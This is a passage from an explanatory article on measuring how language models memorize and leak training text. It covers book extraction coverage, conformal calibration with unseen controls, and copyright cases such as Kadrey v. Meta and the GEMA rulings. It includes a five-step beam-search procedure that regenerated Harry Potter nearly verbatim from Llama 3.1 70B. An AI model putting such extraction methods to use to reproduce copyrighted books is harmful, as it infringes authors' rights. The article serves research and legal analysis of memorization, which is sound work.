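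A suffix counts as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues meant this threshold to be strict and later recalibrated it with unseen text.

To summarize a book in one number, the team calculated its *extraction coverage*, the share of its characters that lie inside at least one extracted suffix:

coverage(τ) = | ∪ span(z) | / L, for all sequences z with p_z ≥ τ

Here p_z is the suffix probability of sequence z, τ is the threshold, span(z) is the set of character positions in the suffix, and L is the number of characters in the book. The symbol ∪ merges overlapping spans, so each character counts once. Suppose two suffixes in a 1,000-character text pass the threshold, one covering characters 201 to 400 and the other 301 to 500. Together they cover 300 characters, so the coverage is 30%.

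Coverage is usually higher than the share of sequences that pass. Suppose every suffix is 200 characters long and a new sequence starts every ten characters. Each character then lies inside about twenty suffixes, and it counts as covered if any one of them passes. If only every twentieth sequence passed, coverage would be 100% but the extraction rate would be 5%. Coverage is therefore a good way to find memorized passages, but it doesn't show how reliably a randomly chosen prefix would work.

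### Low averages and memorized books

For comparison, the team calculated ordinary extraction rates. They drew 4,000 books at random from Books3, tested ten separate sequences from each, and did this three times for each of 13 models. At the 0.1% threshold, the rates ranged from under 0.2% for Phi 4 to about 0.6% for Llama 3.1 70B. Defendants in copyright cases often cite small averages like these when they describe memorization as a rare bug.

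But the model could average 0.6% by memorizing a few sentences from nearly every book, or by memorizing 1,200 of the 200,000 books from cover to cover and nothing from the others.

The coverage results are closer to the second pattern, though many books fall in between. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models were trained on both books.

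| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

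Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce over two-fifths of *Harry Potter* in fifty-token pieces, each with a probability of at least 50%. Lowering that threshold to 0.1% raises its coverage of the book to about 96.3%.

The 90.89% is not directly comparable with the 0.6% average, because coverage requires only one of many overlapping suffixes to pass, whereas the average counts separate sequences. *Sandman Slim* is the fairer comparison because the team measured it in the same way, and no model reached 0.4% on it at any threshold.

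As the Pythia rows show, the model reproduced almost none of *Harry Potter*, even though the book was in its training data. So a publisher who ran this test on a model with secret training data and found nothing could not conclude that the developer had left the book out.

Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2% at the 0.1% threshold even in Llama 3.1 70B. Others fell in the middle, such as *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen books. Its coverage was about 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B, two models of similar size. Newer Llama versions tended to memorize more of a given book than older ones of the same size. Size alone therefore explains little of the variation between large models, and differences in training probably explain much of the rest.

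Some of the middling results also depended on prefix length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with fifty-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her*, coverage stayed very low even with the longest prefixes. One book that took about an hour and a half to test with fifty-token prefixes took roughly 13 hours with 800-token prefixes, so the team tried long prefixes on only a few books. Some of the other low scores may understate memorization as much as the fifty-token score for *Beloved* did.

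### Regenerating *Harry Potter* from its opening words

A model with high coverage may still be unable to recite a book from beginning to end. The sliding-window test provides fifty correct tokens before every suffix, whereas a model that has to continue from its own output might make a mistake early and never return to the text.

Cooper and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B and the first *Harry Potter* book. They used about 100 lines of ordinary generation code:

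1. Prompt the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first six tokens of the first chapter.
2. Generate fifty tokens by beam search, keeping the eight most probable candidates at each step.
3. Add these tokens to the prompt and generate fifty more.
4. Once the prompt reaches 3,000 tokens, drop the oldest fifty each time the model adds new ones.
5. If the model signals the end of the document, as it tended to do at the end of a chapter, replace that signal with the next chapter heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE".

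The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. After the first 3,000 tokens, the prompt no longer contained the opening words, so the model was working from its own output apart from the chapter headings. After small adjustments for italics and ellipses, a word-by-word comparison gave a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in spacing, capitalization and other formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

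This is stronger evidence than the coverage figure because it doesn't require owning the book. It also shows that a fifty-token prefix can understate what a model has memorized. With up to 3,000 tokens of context, the model reproduced passages that it had produced only unreliably from fifty. Beam search involves no random choice, so one run is enough to produce the copy.

The researchers call the result an existence proof, and it is not typical. They chose this book because its coverage was so high, and they tried a handful of settings before producing the copy. They report that most of the other books they tested are very different from this one. They also added the chapter headings by hand, although someone who had never seen the book could have done the same.

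### Testing books that the models had not seen

To check that the threshold did not count unmemorized text, the team ran the same test in two situations where memorizing the book itself was impossible or very unlikely. They varied the prefix length from 25 to 800 tokens, in case a long prefix made any suffix easy to predict.

One control used Phi 4, a 14-billion-parameter model whose developers trained it mainly on synthetic text and did not include whole copyrighted books. The test found extractable text in only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These areas included verses from the King James Bible and part of Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, both of which Coates quotes. No text unique to the book passed the threshold at any prefix length.

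The other control used four books published between March and July 2025, after the training data of every tested model had ended. The team ran them mainly through Llama models. In Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed the threshold of 1 in 1,000 in Llama 3.1 70B. Among the other sequences, about 62,000 in all, the most probable suffix had a chance of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion, about ten trillion times lower than the threshold.

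The models had already memorized the quotations and notices, so these matches are not false alarms. The same words almost certainly appeared many times in the training data, in Bibles, speeches and other books from the same publisher.

This explanation risks being circular, because a control can never fail if researchers can dismiss any match in it as a common quotation. Cooper and colleagues reduced this risk by searching for every sequence they had extracted from Phi 4, and they found each one in several places on the internet. They could also extract nearly all of these passages from the other models. This doesn't prove that the passages were in Phi 4's training data, which is not public. However, an extracted sentence of Coates's own that appeared nowhere else would have revealed a false alarm, and they found none.

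When a model's training data is secret, a match in a widely quoted passage is poor evidence that the developer trained the model on the book. The seven largest models in the study, including those from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google, all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, and both contain famous lines that many websites quote.

Phi 4 is an imperfect control for older books, because its developers used some public-domain works. The team extracted a fair amount of *The Great Gatsby* from it, for instance.

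### What fifty tokens mean to an auditor and to a court

A privacy auditor looks for any leak. Fifty tokens can hold someone's full name, address and telephone number, so a single match may be a serious failure even if the model has memorized nothing else in the document.

One match means much less for a novel. Fifty tokens are 0.05% of a book of 100,000 tokens, and they may belong to a copyright notice or a Bible verse that the author didn't write. The method is also impractical for reading a novel. Cooper and colleagues point out that the reader would need at least half the book to supply the prefixes, and might have to sort through 1,000 outputs for each suffix without knowing which was correct. A court is more interested in how much of a particular work can be extracted and how easily. The auditor's overall extraction rate measures neither, but coverage helps show how much, and the recovery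 of *Harry Potter* from six tokens helps show how easily.

Fifty tokens are a trivial part of a novel but may be a whole verse of a song, so a fixed suffix length can't serve as a legal threshold for every kind of work.

American courts also face the separate question of whether the model itself is a copy of the works it has memorized. Fifty-token matches are relevant here even if no user would ever run the test, because they are evidence of what the weights contain. Cooper and colleagues argue that Llama 3.1 70B could be a derivative work of *Harry Potter* under copyright law, since it has incorporated a substantial amount of the book's protected expression. Each download of the model might then count as distributing a copy. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work, and a court could order the model destroyed.

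The same measurements also help defendants oppose class actions. Authors who bring one generally have to show that their claims raise the same legal and factual issues. Memorization varies so much between books, even books by one author, that each plaintiff may need a separate test. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorization.

### Fifty tokens in *Kadrey v. Meta*

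Thirteen authors, including Kadrey and Coates, sued Meta for training Llama on their books. On June 25, 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that the training was fair use. US law's fair use doctrine permits some copying without the owner's consent. Its most important factor is whether the copying harms the market for the original work.

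Experts for both sides had tried to get Llama to reproduce text from the plaintiffs' books. Meta's expert used prompts designed to draw out training text and got no more than fifty tokens from any model. The plaintiffs' expert got fifty tokens in 60% of her tests with the Llama model that reproduced text most readily. She also testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

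Chhabria accepted that a model that could generate large parts of a book would threaten the book's market, because people would read the output instead. But he found that Llama could not produce enough of these books to have that effect. He compared the case with an earlier one in which an appeals court allowed Google Books to show search snippets that could add up to 16% of a book.

The 60% is the success rate for individual attempts, each of which produced a passage a sentence or two long. It is not the share of any book that the expert recovered. Chhabria described tokens as words and punctuation marks, and in places his opinion gives the limit as 50 words. Fifty tokens are closer to 25 words, by the average that Carlini and colleagues measured in the Pile.

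The limit of fifty may also come from the test rather than from Llama. If the experts stopped each attempt after fifty tokens, as is standard, they could not tell whether the model would have continued for another page. To find out, they would have had to let the model continue, or combine many short matches into a coverage figure.

The book study supports the judge's finding for some plaintiffs and complicates it for others. Its 14 models had memorized almost nothing of *Sandman Slim* or of plaintiff David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly*. However, given longer prefixes, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced most of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, except for one stretch of about 45,000 characters that it did not reproduce at any prefix length. The experts in the case may have tested different versions of the models, because the study used base models and Meta had further trained its models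 to stop them from reciting copyrighted text. Mark Lemley, who led the study's legal analysis with Amy Cyphert, was also one of Meta's lawyers in the case.

Authors and technology companies interpret the ruling differently. The Authors Guild (2025) maintains that Meta won only on technical grounds, because the plaintiffs had not offered enough evidence of market harm. The opinion largely supports this. Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that the plaintiffs had barely developed their best argument, which was that AI-written books would flood the market. The plaintiffs did present measurements to support their argument about recitation, but it failed because the measured amounts were too small.

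### Rulings in Munich and the dispute in New York

Two later rulings in Germany did depend on memorization, though neither relied on a fifty-token count. In November 2025, a Munich court decided a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, had brought against OpenAI over song lyrics by nine well-known authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA's evidence was that the chatbot returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple queries. The judges held that memorizing the lyrics in the model was itself an act of reproduction, as Meese explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025). They also held that the exception for text and data mining, which covers the preparation of training data, did not apply to such memorization.

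This evidence was probably more persuasive than a prefix-completion test because a user can ask for the words of a song without supplying the preceding fifty tokens, and the output is what an ordinary customer would see. It is also much less systematic, since it can prove that a model has memorized a particular song but doesn't provide a memorization rate or an estimate of how many other songs the model has memorized.

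On July 31, 2026, the same court largely upheld GEMA's claims against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that the earlier decision against OpenAI is under appeal. Conventus Law reports that in the Suno case the court also applied US law to the training in America and rejected the fair use defence. It distinguished the American cases because GEMA had proved concrete reproduction of the works.

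The way GEMA obtained the songs may matter on appeal. The court called GEMA's prompts simple and open-ended, but The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* questions that description because GEMA had entered the complete lyrics. Long prefixes in tests on text draw a similar objection, because the tester already supplies much of the original.

Authors and publishers are suing OpenAI in a group of cases in New York, and the two sides disagree about how much weight *Kadrey* should carry. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents creators, argues that the defendants are wrong to rely on it. In its motion for a ruling without trial, OpenAI (2026) includes a section on how it prevents its models from reciting training text. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), a law professor's brief supporting the defence on fair use, asks the court to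 consider what the models produce "under realistic conditions". By that standard, a match that requires fifty tokens of the original and hundreds of attempts would be weak evidence. The motions were still pending when Sag submitted the brief on October 29, 2026.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, think American courts applying current law will most likely take a similar approach to the weights themselves and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. They find this result unsatisfying as policy. *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B would probably count as a copy, since six tokens and a short program are enough to recover it, while *Sandman Slim* clearly would not. *Beloved* would be much harder to decide, because the model can reproduce most of the novel, but only if the user already has long passages of it to use as prompts.

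## Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2: setting the threshold with unseen text

A chat model will usually repeat a passage when asked to, whether or not the passage was in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B the first fifty tokens of each of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and asked it to repeat them exactly. It succeeded with 70.1% of them, and with 70.6% of another 3,000 entries from after its training data ended.

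A tester who tried only the training text might have reported that the model had memorized 70% of it. The result on unseen text shows that this figure is no evidence of memorization. The 2020 work on GPT-2 avoided this problem by using only short prompts, because a ban on the word "repeat" is easy to get around, for instance by asking the model to put the sentence in lower case. Cooper and colleagues don't restrict the prompts, but they run the same procedure on comparable unseen text and count a result as memorization only if it exceeds what the unseen text produces.

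### From a control group to a decision rule

Earlier studies, including some by the same team, used unseen text as an informal check. They chose a threshold such as a suffix probability of 0.1%, confirmed that unseen text rarely reached it, and kept it. The new method calculates the threshold from the unseen text. It uses a conformal test, a general statistical method that judges a new observation by its rank among known ones. The steps are:

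1. Choose the passages to test, called candidates, and collect N control passages that were not in the training data. The controls should match the candidates in source, format, length and anything else that affects how predictable they are.
2. Choose a false-positive rate α, the share of unseen passages that the test may wrongly call memorized.
3. Score every control with the same model, prompting rule and decoding method. Here the score is the suffix probability.
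4. Rank the control scores from highest to lowest. Multiply α by N + 1, round down to a whole number K, and take the K-th highest score as the threshold.
5. Score each candidate in the same way, and claim memorization only if its score is above the threshold.

The same rule can be written as a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

The test claims memorization when p is no larger than α.

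With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, step 4 gives 0.001 × 5,001 = 5.001, so K is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. A candidate that scores just above the threshold has four controls ahead of it, so its p-value is 5/5,001, or 0.09998%, and it passes. A candidate that ties with the fifth control has a p-value of 6/5,001, or 0.12%, and fails.

Suppose a candidate is really an unseen passage, chosen in the same way as the controls. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5 in 5,001 chance of ranking in the top five. This holds for any distribution of scores because it depends only on their ranks.

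The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 5,000 controls, the lowest possible false-positive rate is 1 in 5,001, or 0.02%. A rate of 0.001% would require 99,999 controls.

The preference for false-positive rates as low as 0.1% comes from research on membership inference. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that an attack should be judged by how many training examples it finds at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less, and found that most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard. Their attack compares the model with many others, some trained with the example and some without it, whereas the conformal test needs only one model and a supply of unseen text.

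### Ten tokens against fifty

Cooper and colleagues ran the test on the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 candidate passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a fifty-token prefix and a suffix of either ten or fifty tokens.

They began with the standard greedy test. It has only two possible scores, match and no match, so there is no threshold to adjust. The controls instead give a floor, the false-positive rate that comes with the test:

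floor = (number of controls reproduced + 1) / (N + 1)

| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | Floor | Floor as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

With ten-token suffixes, the model completes 7.54% of training passages and completes unseen passages about a quarter as often, so a test on training passages alone would wrongly attribute all of the 7.54% to memorization. The comparison can't identify which matches are memorized. With fifty-token suffixes, the model reproduced 37 training passages and one control. That control turned out to contain text from before the cut-off, so the 5% is too high.

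The team also tried every suffix length from one to fifty tokens. With one token, the model was right for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls. The gap was widest at three tokens, at about ten percentage points, but the model was still right for about 22% of the controls. Choosing the length with the largest gap would therefore produce a test that wrongly flags more than a fifth of unseen text.

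A fair comparison of two suffix lengths has to hold the false-positive rate constant, which is possible with suffix probabilities. At a rate of 0.1%, the threshold for ten-token suffixes is a probability of 0.95. For fifty-token suffixes it is 0.0000089, or about 1 in 112,000. Cooper and colleagues then subtract the matches that unseen text would produce anyway:

calibrated memorization rate = share of training passages above the threshold − false-positive rate

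The result is 2.64% for fifty-token suffixes and 1.06% for ten-token suffixes, whereas the greedy test gave a higher result for ten tokens than for fifty. About 137 of the 5,000 passages passed with fifty tokens and 58 with ten. In each case, about five would have passed even if none of the passages had been in the training data.

A longer suffix gives fewer matches but better evidence. Suppose, for example, that a model gives each token of a memorized passage a probability of 0.98 and each token of a predictable but unseen passage a probability of 0.8.

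| Suffix length | Memorized passage | Unseen passage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 82% | 11% | 8 |
| 50 tokens | 36% | 0.0014% | 25,000 |

The model is less likely to reproduce the memorized passage in full at fifty tokens than at ten, so the raw count falls. But the unseen passage becomes so improbable at fifty tokens that the two are hard to confuse. In the real data, a few unseen ten-token endings are almost certain, so the threshold has to be 0.95, which an imperfectly memorized passage can't reach. Hardly any unseen fifty-token endings are that predictable, so the threshold at fifty tokens can be very low.

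It is more than a hundred times lower than the team's earlier 0.1% cut-off, so that cut-off was very conservative for this kind of text.

The method also makes it easier to compare models of different sizes. Larger models predict unseen text better, which raises their control scores, so giving each model its own threshold keeps this improvement from counting as memorization. Cooper and colleagues compared three sizes of OLMo 2 with fifty-token suffixes, this time sampling from the full vocabulary. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the calibrated rates were 7.62% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.08% for the 13-billion and 11.38% for the 32-billion. At 0.1%, they were 2.74%, 3.68% and 3.70%. Larger models seem to memorize more, although the difference between the two largest nearly disappears at the stricter false-positive rate.

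### What the false-positive rate covers

The 0.1% false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls the team could have drawn. The threshold from any one set may have a higher or lower true rate. With 5,000 controls, the true rate lies between 0.03% and 0.21% in 95% of draws, and it exceeds 0.1% in 44% of them.

The rate also applies to one passage at a time. This hardly matters for OLMo 2, because all the candidates are known to be training text, but it is important to an auditor searching for training text in a model with secret data. Suppose the auditor tests 10,000 passages, only 100 of which were in the training data. If the model resembles OLMo 2, about three of the 100 will pass, along with about ten of the other 9,900, so most of the passages that pass will be false alarms.

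The simplest statistical correction for this, the Bonferroni correction, limits the chance of making even one false claim, but it needs a very large number of controls. With 5,000 controls, an auditor who wanted to keep that chance below 5% could test only 250 passages. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false claims on the list, is more practical. Cooper and colleagues suggest it for future work but did not try it.

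### Short matches and prompts that give away the answer

The repeat-after-me prompt is an extreme case, but more serious tests can have the same flaw. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model produce it. They calculate

compression ratio = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

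and treat any ratio above 1 as memorization. A search program looks for the prompt, which is usually gibberish. The method has real advantages. It doesn't require a choice of prefix length, and it can detect memorized text in a model whose developer has merely told it not to recite.

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran controls on random token strings and on sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training, and never found a prompt shorter than the text that produced it. They concluded that the method was robust against false positives. But they ran these controls only on Pythia models, while some of their main results concern other models and famous quotations.

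Cooper and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt that produced a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", a ratio of 1.21. They also found a 22-token prompt that produced a 23-token remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. That ratio is 1.05, so the remark counts as memorized. The prompt included several of the remark's words, such as "allowed", "worst" and "possible scenario".

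This one counterexample shows that a ratio of 1 can't be assumed to be a safe threshold. It doesn't show how often the original method gives false alarms, because the team changed the success rule after finding that the published code often accepted prompts that didn't produce the text. The new rule required an average probability of 90% per token (a geometric mean), which allows the whole 23-token remark a probability as low as 9%. By the conformal formula, a single control supports a false-positive rate of only 50%, and reaching 0.1% would take 999 recent remarks of this kind.

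Schwarzschild (2024), in *Rethinking LLM memorization*, a shorter account of the work, suggests that courts treat the ratio as one piece of evidence among several, not as a decisive test. That seems reasonable if someone runs matched controls.

Very short matches raise similar doubts. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Xinyue Liu and colleagues reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. They gave the model a detailed plot summary of each excerpt, generated 100 versions, and counted every run of five or more words that also appeared in the book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five words are far too few. The usual fifty tokens come to about 37 words of English, though the average in the Pile was only 25, presumably because code and formulas use more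 tokens. A model could also assemble many five-word runs from the names and phrases in the summary.

Of the 243 results in that paper, 24 show coverage of 20% to 51% with no run of more than 20 matching words. But some outputs matched hundreds of words in a row, and Cooper accepts these as genuine extraction. The proper control would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. Until someone does, we don't know how much of the 85–90% is memorization.

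### Four books and their authors' later work

A rights holder usually cares about one book, not a rate for a large collection. There is then no population to sample from and no false-positive rate to set. Cooper and colleagues instead paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. They calculated the probability of every overlapping fifty-token suffix in both books, and used the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten, as the threshold for the older one. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model were:

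| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Coverage above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

The team first had to remove quotations of older text from the newer books, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" that recur in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The highest score sets the threshold, so one famous verse could push it close to 1 and hide nearly all the memorization in the older book. The team used Claude to search the web for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checked each passage before removing it.

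The thresholds depend heavily on which newer book serves as the control. In the team's earlier study of books, the most probable original passage in Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life* had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ in the same model, at least 100,000 times higher than any threshold in the table. With 10⁻¹⁶ as the threshold, coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* falls from 68.5% to 55.6%. Most of the measured coverage remains, but the exact percentage is a rough estimate.

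Matching by author leaves another difference between the books. By the time Llama 3.1 was trained, people had been summarizing and discussing *The Da Vinci Code* online for twenty years, and nobody had written about the plot of *The Secret of Secrets*. A suffix probability of 10⁻²¹ means an average of about 38% per token. A model trained on other text about the characters and plot might predict the older book slightly better than the newer one without having memorized its wording. This could explain some of the passages just above the threshold, but it can't plausibly explain those the model reproduces after a few attempts.

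### Memorized but out of reach

A user will never see a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹. Someone would have to sample about 3 × 10²¹ times for a 95% chance of producing it at least once. At a thousand samples per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues therefore use 100,000 samples as an example of a realistic limit. A suffix then needs a probability of about 1 in 33,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing. In *The Da Vinci Code*, such suffixes cover 12.3% of the book, or 18.7% if the output may differ from the original by up to five edits. Another 56% of the book passes the threshold for exact text and so counts as memorized by the team's standard, but it is practically impossible to extract by sampling.

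They propose to reserve the term *extractable memorization* for text that meets two conditions:

1. The score is above the threshold set by matched unseen text.
2. A fixed procedure produces the text within n queries with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The tester chooses n and δ, which were 100,000 and 5% in this example. The procedure can be random sampling or another decoding method that uses similar compute. The choice of method matters because beam search, with about as much compute as 20 samples, recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. That included 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed.

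In court, the 68.5% may be more relevant to whether the weights contain a copy of the book, and the 12.3% to what users can get out of the model. Even the lower figure applies only if the user already has the fifty tokens before each suffix.

The gap between the two figures is much smaller for Wikipedia. Producing a suffix at the OLMo 2 threshold with 95% probability would take about 335,000 samples, which requires a lot of compute but is possible. Encyclopedia entries often follow set formulas, so unseen entries can reach much higher probabilities than unseen fiction, which raises the threshold.

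### When the controls don't match

All these results assume that the controls are as predictable as the candidates would be if the model had never seen them. A cut-off date doesn't guarantee this, because texts from before and after it also differ in vocabulary, topic and style (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that these differences can be enough to tell the two groups apart without using the model. It also warns that groups that look alike on average may still differ in their outliers. This is a particular concern for the conformal test, because the five highest of 5,000 controls set its threshold.

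Wikipedia entries from 2024 often concern people and events that appear little in OLMo 2's training data. They may therefore score lower than unseen entries from 2021 to 2023 would have, which would make the threshold too low and raise the true false-positive rate above 0.1%. This could inflate the calibrated rate, but it is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 37 matches to one.

One remedy is to compare text from just before and just after the cut-off. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) describes a study that did this with scientific papers published within a month of the cut-off. However, it adds that some developers, including OpenAI, acknowledge that their training data may contain material from after the official cut-off. The best control is a random selection of passages left out of training, as in Hubble, but only someone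 who trains the model can arrange that.

Contaminated controls, which contain text the model did see, cause the opposite error. Cooper and colleagues found 12 among their 5,000 Wikipedia controls, ten of which had some of the highest scores. At the strictest false-positive rate, 0.02%, where the top control alone sets the threshold, the calibrated rate was 0.44%. Removing the 12 raised it to 3.06%. The team left them in for its main results, so the contamination biases the 2.64% downward.

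Contaminated controls make the test more cautious, but removing them is risky. A researcher who looks for reasons to discard only the high-scoring controls can lower the threshold until almost any passage exceeds it. It is safer to report the results with and without the contaminated controls, as the team did for Wikipedia. Given the deletion experiments, the search for contaminated controls also has to include near-duplicates.

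For some works, no matched control can exist. Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in every large training set, and there will be no new ones to use as unseen text. A tester could use recent detective stories by other authors, but a high score would show only that the Holmes stories are more predictable to the model than modern crime fiction. Cooper and colleagues accept such comparisons if the tester describes the controls clearly. They also suggest using the highest threshold from several control books, which for their four pairs is 10⁻²¹.

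As with the greedy test, a passage that fails may still be memorized. The method limits false alarms but not the number of memorized passages it misses, so the calibrated rate is a lower bound even when the controls match perfectly. The result for *Killer Instinct* applies only to fifty-token prefixes and the team's scoring method. Longer prefixes might reveal more memorization, as they did for *Beloved*.

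## Comma and DFM Decoder: training prefixes against ordinary prompts

Ordinary users don't type fifty tokens of a training document, so the prefix-completion test alone doesn't show how often they receive copied text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured copying in the same models with both training prefixes and ordinary prompts. Short sentences drew out far less training text than training prefixes did. In most cases, however, the models copied at least as much with no prompt.

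### Five kinds of prompt

The team chose three open models whose complete training data they could search. Comma was trained on the Common Pile, a collection of about 464 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained further on a mix of two-thirds Dynaword (a Danish collection) and one-third Common Pile. OLMo 3 32B was trained on Dolma 3, which has about 6 trillion tokens.

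Each model received five kinds of prompt:

- **Training prefix:** fifty tokens from a training document.
- **Related sentence:** a sentence from a source outside the training data, chosen because it resembled the training text.
- **Generic sentence:** a sentence of about 12 tokens with no particular connection to the training data.
- **One word:** a single common word.
- **No prompt:** the model starts a text on its own.

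Barmina and colleagues collected 10,000 outputs for each kind. For the prefixes and sentences, they sampled ten outputs for each of 1,000 prompts. They then searched the training data for every stretch of every output. The table gives the share of outputs that contain a copied span of at least fifty tokens, not counting loops in which the model repeats itself:

| Prompt | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
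|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prefix | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| Related sentence | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Generic sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| One word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| No prompt | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |

A stricter measure counts only outputs of at least fifty tokens that appear in full in a training document. With training prefixes as prompts, 0.32% of Comma's outputs met this standard. With generic sentences as prompts, about one in 10,000 outputs from Comma and from OLMo 3 met it, and none from DFM Decoder did.

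To relate the two conditions, the team defined a propensity score:

propensity = rate with ordinary prompts ÷ (rate with ordinary prompts + rate with training prefixes)

A score of 0.5 means that training prefixes and ordinary prompts produce copied text equally often. A score of 1 means that only the ordinary prompts produced copied text, so a prefix test would have missed it. For fifty-token spans, Comma scores 0.065 with generic sentences and 0.565 with no prompt. The score doesn't measure how often the model copies, since two rates of 40% and two rates of 0.01% both give 0.5.

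### Two figures for the same prefixes

When Comma received training prefixes, 13.6% of its outputs contained a copied span, but only 2.15% began with the true continuation. An output contains a copied span if any fifty consecutive tokens in it occur anywhere in the training data. It begins with the true continuation only if its first fifty tokens match those that followed the prefix in the original document, ignoring differences in whitespace.

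Suppose the prefix comes from a program file. The model writes a different function from the one in the file, and then starts a new file with a standard software licence. The licence is a copied span, but the output doesn't contain the true continuation.

Text of this kind explains much of the gap. The team inspected 100 of Comma's prefix outputs, chosen mainly for their long matches. Of the 76 with a copied span of at least fifty tokens, 51 were mostly code and 28 contained a licence or copyright notice, with some overlap. In 40% of all the prefix outputs with such a span, the opening of the longest span occurred at least 100 times in the training data. Similarly, in the GPT-Neo experiment, accepting any continuation found in the Pile roughly doubled the match rate for sequences with 100 copies.

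The 2.15% figure is the closer equivalent of an ordinary extraction rate, though it comes from random sampling instead of greedy decoding. Nearly three-fifths of the true continuations came from only 26 of the 1,000 prefixes, those taken from sequences with ten or more copies. Comma completed these 48.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the 938 sequences with one exact copy.

Sampling hardly changed which passages Comma could complete. Comma produced the true continuation at least once in ten attempts for 3.1% of prefixes, and for those prefixes it succeeded in 6.9 attempts on average. Copied spans appeared less consistently across attempts. At least one of the ten outputs contained a copied span of fifty tokens for 35.9% of training prefixes and 7.2% of generic sentences, so a user who asks for several versions is much more likely to receive copied text than one who asks for a single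 version.

### What the models copy without a prompt

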